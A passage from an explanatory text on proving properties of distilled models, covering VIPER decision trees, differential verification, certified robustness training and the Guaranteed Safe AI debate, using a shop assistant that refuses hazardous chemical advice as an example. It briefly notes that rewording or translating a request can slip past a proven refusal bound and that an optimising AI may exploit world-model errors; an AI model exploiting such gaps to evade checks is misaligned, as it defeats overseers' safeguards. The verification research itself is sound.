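Larger networks need many more splits. A verifier can also split on a neuron, treating negative and positive inputs to it as separate cases. If 300 neurons could have either sign of input, there are up to $2^{300}$ combinations, or about $2\times10^{90}$. Good verifiers rule out most of them early, but the worst-case running time is still exponential in the size of the network (De Palma, 2026, *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*).

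The proof for the tiny student covers every pair of numbers in the square, whether or not any training message produced that pair. But if the program that computes $b$ doesn't work on Welsh, a Welsh request for the gas might get $a=0.6$ and $b=0.1$. The output is then −0.4, and the student helps. The proof is still correct, because this pair is outside the square.

### Distilling into a decision tree

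Choosing a type of student that is easy to check can make proofs feasible. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) distilled neural networks into decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, each comparing one number with a threshold, until it reaches an action. Most of the teachers were networks that had learned games and control tasks by reinforcement learning.

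Their method, VIPER, is a version of DAgger that concentrates on the situations where a mistake costs most. It picks each state $s$ for training with a probability proportional to

$$V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the total future reward if the player takes action $a$ now and the teacher plays from then on, and $V(s)$ is the same total if the teacher also chooses the current action. In Atari Pong, the weight is large when the ball is about to reach the paddle, because the wrong move loses the game, and near zero when the ball is far away, because every move is about equally good. A tree that played Pong perfectly needed 769 nodes when trained with VIPER and 7,967 with DAgger, and the smaller tree was over ten times faster to check.

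Bastani and colleagues proved a performance limit for a close relative of VIPER, but that proof needs a convex loss, which decision trees don't have. The assurance comes from checking the finished tree:

| Task | Nodes in the tree | What the proof establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Toy version of Pong | 31 | After a repair, the paddle never misses the ball |
| Balancing a pole on a cart that moves right | As few as 3 | The pole stays up for the first ten time steps |
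| Balancing a pole on a cart that stays put | 3, with a formula at each end point | From any state close enough to upright and still, the system settles there |
| Atari Pong | 769 | At five game states, how far the state can change before the tree's move does |

The toy Pong proof covers games of any length. The verifier checked that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. Each return puts the ball back in the upper half, so the same result applies again, however long the game lasts.

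The first attempt at this proof failed. The tree had played perfectly in trial games, but the verifier found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle moves back and forth and can miss the ball. The neural teacher did not fail from that position, so distillation had introduced the fault. Bastani and colleagues found that the proof succeeded if they either added a question at the top of the tree or made the paddle slightly longer.

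The other proofs are weaker. The two about balancing a pole on a cart only approximate the physics. For the proof that the cart stays in place, the researchers first tried a neural teacher and a tree distilled from it. Both had perfect scores, because the score required only that the pole not fall, but neither was stable. The researchers had to switch to a teacher designed for stability, a standard control algorithm. For Atari Pong, they had no formula for how the game responds to a move, so they couldn't prove anything about winning. But they could check the tree in under three seconds per game state. A verifier for neural networks, run on a comparable network, took between 12 and 649 seconds at four of the same states and timed out after an hour at the fifth.

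Later work has identified limits of VIPER and extended it. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that the tree performs poorly when no tree approximates the teacher well. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees don't balance size and performance as well as possible. According to *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), people can't follow VIPER's deep trees, even though a program can check them. *MAVIPER* (2022) extends the method to tasks with several agents.

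The shop could use a tree to decide refunds from a few numbers, such as the days since delivery and the requested refund as a share of the price paid. The owners record the large model's decisions, distil them into a tree, and check every path that ends in a payment. If each of these paths requires the share to be at most 100%, the tree never pays back more than the customer paid. The proof assumes the numbers are right, so they should come from the order database. If a language model reads the price from the customer's message instead, the customer can lie about it.

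### Bounding the difference from the teacher

A second route keeps the student as a neural network and proves that it stays close to its teacher. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, consider three meanings of "close". Each applies to every input $x$ in a chosen region:

- **$\varepsilon$ equivalence:** the outputs differ by less than $\varepsilon$, so $\|T(x)-S(x)\| < \varepsilon$.
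- **Top-1 equivalence:** teacher and student give the same answer the highest score.
- **$\delta$-Top-1 equivalence:** they give the same answer the highest score whenever the teacher's confidence in its answer is at least $\delta$.

Any of these would be a relative guarantee for the whole region. If the owners proved the last one with $\delta = 0.9$, the student would choose to refuse wherever in the region the teacher gave refusing a probability of at least 90%.

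Verifying the two networks separately and then comparing the results can overestimate how much they differ, because it ignores the fact that both receive the same input. Suppose the input $x$ lies between 0 and 10, and the first layer computes $2x$ in the teacher and $1.9x$ in the student. The teacher's value is between 0 and 20 and the student's is between 0 and 19, so subtracting the ranges gives a difference between −19 and 20. The true difference is $0.1x$, which is between 0 and 1.

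Differential verification, which *ReluDiff* (2020) applied to neural networks, tracks this difference from layer to layer. If the next layer multiplies by 3 in the teacher and by 3.1 in the student, the new difference is the old difference times the teacher's weight, $3 \times 0.1x$, plus the difference in weights times the student's value, $(3-3.1)\times 1.9x$. The sum is $0.11x$, so the outputs differ by at most 1.1.

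Teuber and colleagues' tool, VeryDiff, tracks how each difference depends on the input, as in this example. They compared it with α,β-CROWN, a leading general-purpose verifier. On networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions, VeryDiff proved $\varepsilon$ equivalence in 150 cases and α,β-CROWN in 121. On networks that read handwritten digits, VeryDiff proved it in 352 cases and α,β-CROWN in 175, although α,β-CROWN was better there at finding inputs on which the two networks differed by more than $\varepsilon$.

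Following the difference between the networks didn't help prove Top-1 equivalence, because when the teacher's two best answers are almost tied, the slightest difference can reverse them. The confidence threshold removes these near-ties. If the teacher is at least 90% confident, its best answer's logit is at least $\ln(0.9/0.1)$, or about 2.2, above any other. If each of the student's logits is within 1 of the teacher's, that answer still leads by at least about 0.2, so the student gives the same answer. On networks that classify particles at CERN, VeryDiff proved this kind of equivalence in 77 cases and α,β-CROWN in 18. Some of those proofs held only where the teacher was 99.99999% confident, which makes them very weak guarantees.

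These methods suit few distilled models. They require teacher and student to have the same number of layers, and they lose their advantage as the two networks' weights diverge. In VeryDiff's tests, the second network was a copy of the first that had been pruned and sometimes trained further. A student with fewer layers and its own starting weights has no such layer-by-layer match with its teacher. The networks are also tiny; the standard collision-avoidance networks have five inputs, 300 neurons and about 13,000 weights. Teuber and colleagues proved that deciding Top-1 equivalence is coNP-complete, which makes it unlikely that any method can always do it quickly.

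### Training students that a verifier can certify

The third route is to train the student so that its properties are easier to prove. Most of this work concerns small changes to images. A network may recognise a photograph but misclassify a copy that looks the same to people, because somebody has made tiny changes to the pixels to mislead it. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 colour values per picture, each from 0 to 255. A certificate with a radius of 2/255 proves that the network gives the right answer as long as no value changes by more than 2. Even counting only whole-number changes, that covers up to about $10^{2147}$ pictures around each original, practically none of which anyone has seen.

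Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, studied whether resistance to such changes passes from teacher to student. They found that two teachers with similar robustness to a standard attack could produce very different students. One teacher withstood the attack on 44.5% of test images, and a small student trained on its answers to ordinary images withstood it on 38.2%. The other teacher withstood it on 45.8%, but the same small network trained on that teacher's answers withstood it on only 5.5%.

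Goldblum and colleagues then trained students to give the same answer on an attacked image as the teacher gives on the original. The first teacher's student now withstood the attack on 50.2% of images, a higher share than its teacher did. These results come from tests against one attack, and a better attack might still succeed.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports an even larger loss with a teacher and student of the same design. Ordinary accuracy did not reveal the loss, because after distillation on ordinary images the student was slightly more accurate than its teacher, at 89.9% compared with 88.7%. But the student withstood a strong set of attacks with a radius of 2/255 on only 30.7% of images, compared with 72.4% for the teacher. In a second test, with a radius of 8/255, the student's figure was 0.5% and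 the teacher's was 42.5%.

To get proofs as well as resistance, Melis and colleagues put interval arithmetic into the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x)\,\|\,S(x_{\text{adv}})\big) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{interval}}$$

Here $x_{\text{adv}}$ is an attacked version of the image $x$, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term is Goldblum and colleagues' idea. The second is the student's loss if the correct answer's lead over each wrong answer were as small as interval arithmetic allows. For the tiny student above, training on the second term would raise the lower limit from −0.1 to above zero, so a verifier could prove the property without splitting.

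De Palma's method also uses intervals, but the student learns to match the teacher's internal features instead of its final probabilities. The table compares teachers and students, with figures in percent. The certified figures cover the first 500 test images of each set.

| Images and radius | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Teacher certified | Student certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
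| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.2 | 81.6 | 1.2 | 64.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 78.2 | 55.1 | 0.0 | 35.8 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.2 | 43.8 | 17.4 | 32.6 |
| ImageNet at 64×64 pixels, 1/255 | 40.3 | 28.2 | 0.0 | 5.6 |

In the first row, the teacher withstood attacks on 73% of the test images, but the verifier, with a limit of ten minutes per image, could prove its robustness on hardly any. The student is less accurate and slightly easier to attack, but far easier to prove things about. (On the last set, students averaged 14.1% certified over all the test images, so the first 500 seem to be unusually hard.)

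A student can therefore have a proven property that nobody can prove of its teacher, but the property comes mostly from the interval training. With a teacher, De Palma's certified share of CIFAR-10 at the smaller radius averaged 64.4%, and accuracy was 81.6%. Without the teacher, but with everything else kept the same, the certified share averaged 63.5% and accuracy was 79.8%. Melis and colleagues' student had a certified share of 65.1% and an accuracy of 79.2%.

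Each certificate covers only one image and those very close to it. The 64.4% is an estimate, from a sample, of how often the verifier would succeed on new photographs from the same source. To certify a new photograph, the developer would have to run the verifier again. Without a label, the result would show that small changes can't alter the student's answer, but not that the answer is right. A picture of a familiar object from an unusual angle is far outside all the certified regions.

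### When a student is provably as robust as its teacher

A proposition in Shao, Yi and colleagues (2021), in *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?*, looks like exactly what the owners want. If small changes up to some size never alter the teacher's answers, they never alter the student's either. The method behind it adds a term to the usual distillation loss:

$$\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_x \ell(S(x),y) - \nabla_x \ell(T(x),y)\big\|$$

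This applies a form of Jacobian matching to the loss. The gradient $\nabla_x \ell$ measures how fast a model's loss changes with each part of the input.

The proposition makes two assumptions. The first is that the student is perfect, meaning its distillation loss is exactly zero on every example in the dataset. Training can only approach this, because part of the loss compares the student's output with the correct label. That part reaches zero only if the student gives the label a probability of exactly 1, which a softmax never produces. The second assumption is that both models behave linearly throughout the region where the teacher is robust.

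An example with a single number shows why the second assumption matters. Let $x$ measure how far a customer has reworded a request for the gas, and suppose the teacher refuses while $2-x$ is positive, so until $x=2$. At $x=0$, the student matches the teacher's value, 2, and its slope, −1. If both models follow straight lines, the lines must be the same, so the student also refuses until $x=2$. But suppose the student's line bends at $x=0.5$ and then falls four times as fast. The student still has the same value and slope as the teacher at $x=0$, but it starts helping at $x=0.875$ instead of $x=2$.

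Networks with ReLU neurons do consist of straight pieces, but the pieces can be very small. Showing that one piece contains the whole region is a verification problem in itself. Shao and colleagues also give a bound that needs neither assumption. For any change $e$ up to size $r$,

$$\big|\ell(S(x+e)) - \ell(T(x+e))\big| \;\le\; \gamma_S + \gamma_T + \ell(S(x)) + \ell(T(x)) + r\,\|\nabla_x \ell(S(x)) - \nabla_x \ell(T(x))\|$$

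where $\gamma_S$ and $\gamma_T$ are the most that each model's loss departs from a straight line within that distance. Everything else on the right is easy to compute. But finding $\gamma_S$ and $\gamma_T$ means searching the entire region for the worst case, which is the kind of search the proposition seemed to avoid.

Matching gradients is still a useful way to train. With it, a student withstood an attack on 37.5% of ImageNet test images, up from 1.5%. But the proposition's guarantee covers only the examples in the dataset and inputs close to them, and it depends on assumptions that nobody has checked for a language model.

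### Why these proofs don't reach language models

The seven-layer network that De Palma and Melis and colleagues used has about 17 million parameters in its usual form for CIFAR-10. Meta's distilled Muse Glimmer has 30 billion, about 1,700 times as many. That is over two million times as many as a collision-avoidance network has. Verifiers have no fixed size limit, because they can handle a larger network if the input region is smaller. But even for image networks, proofs succeed for only a minority of pictures when the pictures are varied or the region is large.

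Language models are also harder to verify than image networks of the same size. Their attention layers multiply computed quantities by each other, and the bounds on such products quickly become loose. A reply takes hundreds of steps, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows ten billion possible continuations after two steps.

Choosing the set of inputs the proof should cover is another problem. A small change to a picture gives another picture, so a region around it has an obvious meaning. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers. A small region around a message's numbers may not contain any other message, and it leaves out the message's Welsh translation, which is far away.

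The owners could instead define a set of messages with a template. If the shop sells 300 products, a template that asks in one fixed wording whether two products are safe together produces 44,850 messages, one for each pair. If the student always chooses its most likely next token, it has only one reply to each message, so running them all checks the whole set without a verifier. But if the template allows five synonyms for each of ten words, the number of messages rises to about 440 billion, too many to run.

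Somebody would still have to judge the replies. Unsafe help has no mathematical definition, so the owners could use a substitute formula, such as "the first word is 'Sorry' with a probability of at least 0.9". This formula is precise, but a reply can begin with "Sorry" and still give the recipe. The owners could also define a harmful reply as one that a judge model flags. The proof would then have to cover both networks, and any mistakes the judge makes would carry over to the guarantee.

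### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers think that proofs should nevertheless become the main basis for trusting powerful AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple and colleagues, describes systems with three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The proof can guarantee a limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

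Bastani and colleagues' toy Pong has all three parts: equations for the ball's motion, the rule that the paddle must never miss, and a program that uses the equations to check whether the decision tree follows the rule. They had no such equations for Atari Pong, so they could prove much less about it.

One argument for the programme is that when a single failure could be catastrophic, a test that puts the failure rate below one in 10,000 isn't good enough. Writing the world model and finding the proofs would take enormous effort, but AI systems could do much of that work. People wouldn't have to trust those systems completely, because checking a finished proof is far easier than finding one.

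Critics mostly doubt the first two parts. A proof holds only in the world the model describes, and nobody has equations that predict how a customer will use an answer or how a new pathogen will spread. If the world model leaves something out, the system can cause harm even though the proof is valid. A capable AI that searches for the best plan the model allows may even tend to choose plans that rely on the model's errors, much as a student under a KL limit can exploit gaps in what its imitator has learned. The specification raises the same difficulty as the word "harmful" in the shop example.

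Supporters can reply that a world model may include uncertainty, so a plan passes only if it is safe under every plausible description of the world. They can also start with narrow tasks, where good models exist. These replies seem strong for tasks like running a power grid or handling refunds, but weak for an assistant that talks to anyone about anything. If the safety check had to cover every way someone might use an answer, most answers would probably fail it.

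A proof about the teacher's weights doesn't apply to the student, whose weights are different, as the tree that missed the ball illustrates. But if a separate program checks each action before it happens, a proof about that program still holds when the student replaces the teacher. The shop could use the large model to propose refunds one month and its student the next, and as long as the same verified tree decided whether to pay, no refund would exceed the price in the database.

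If the critics are right, few of the student's other risks can ever be checked this way. The tree can limit what the assistant does with money, but not what it writes about two bottles under the sink. For that, the owners still depend on how they trained the student, what their tests found, and when the student passes a message to someone else.
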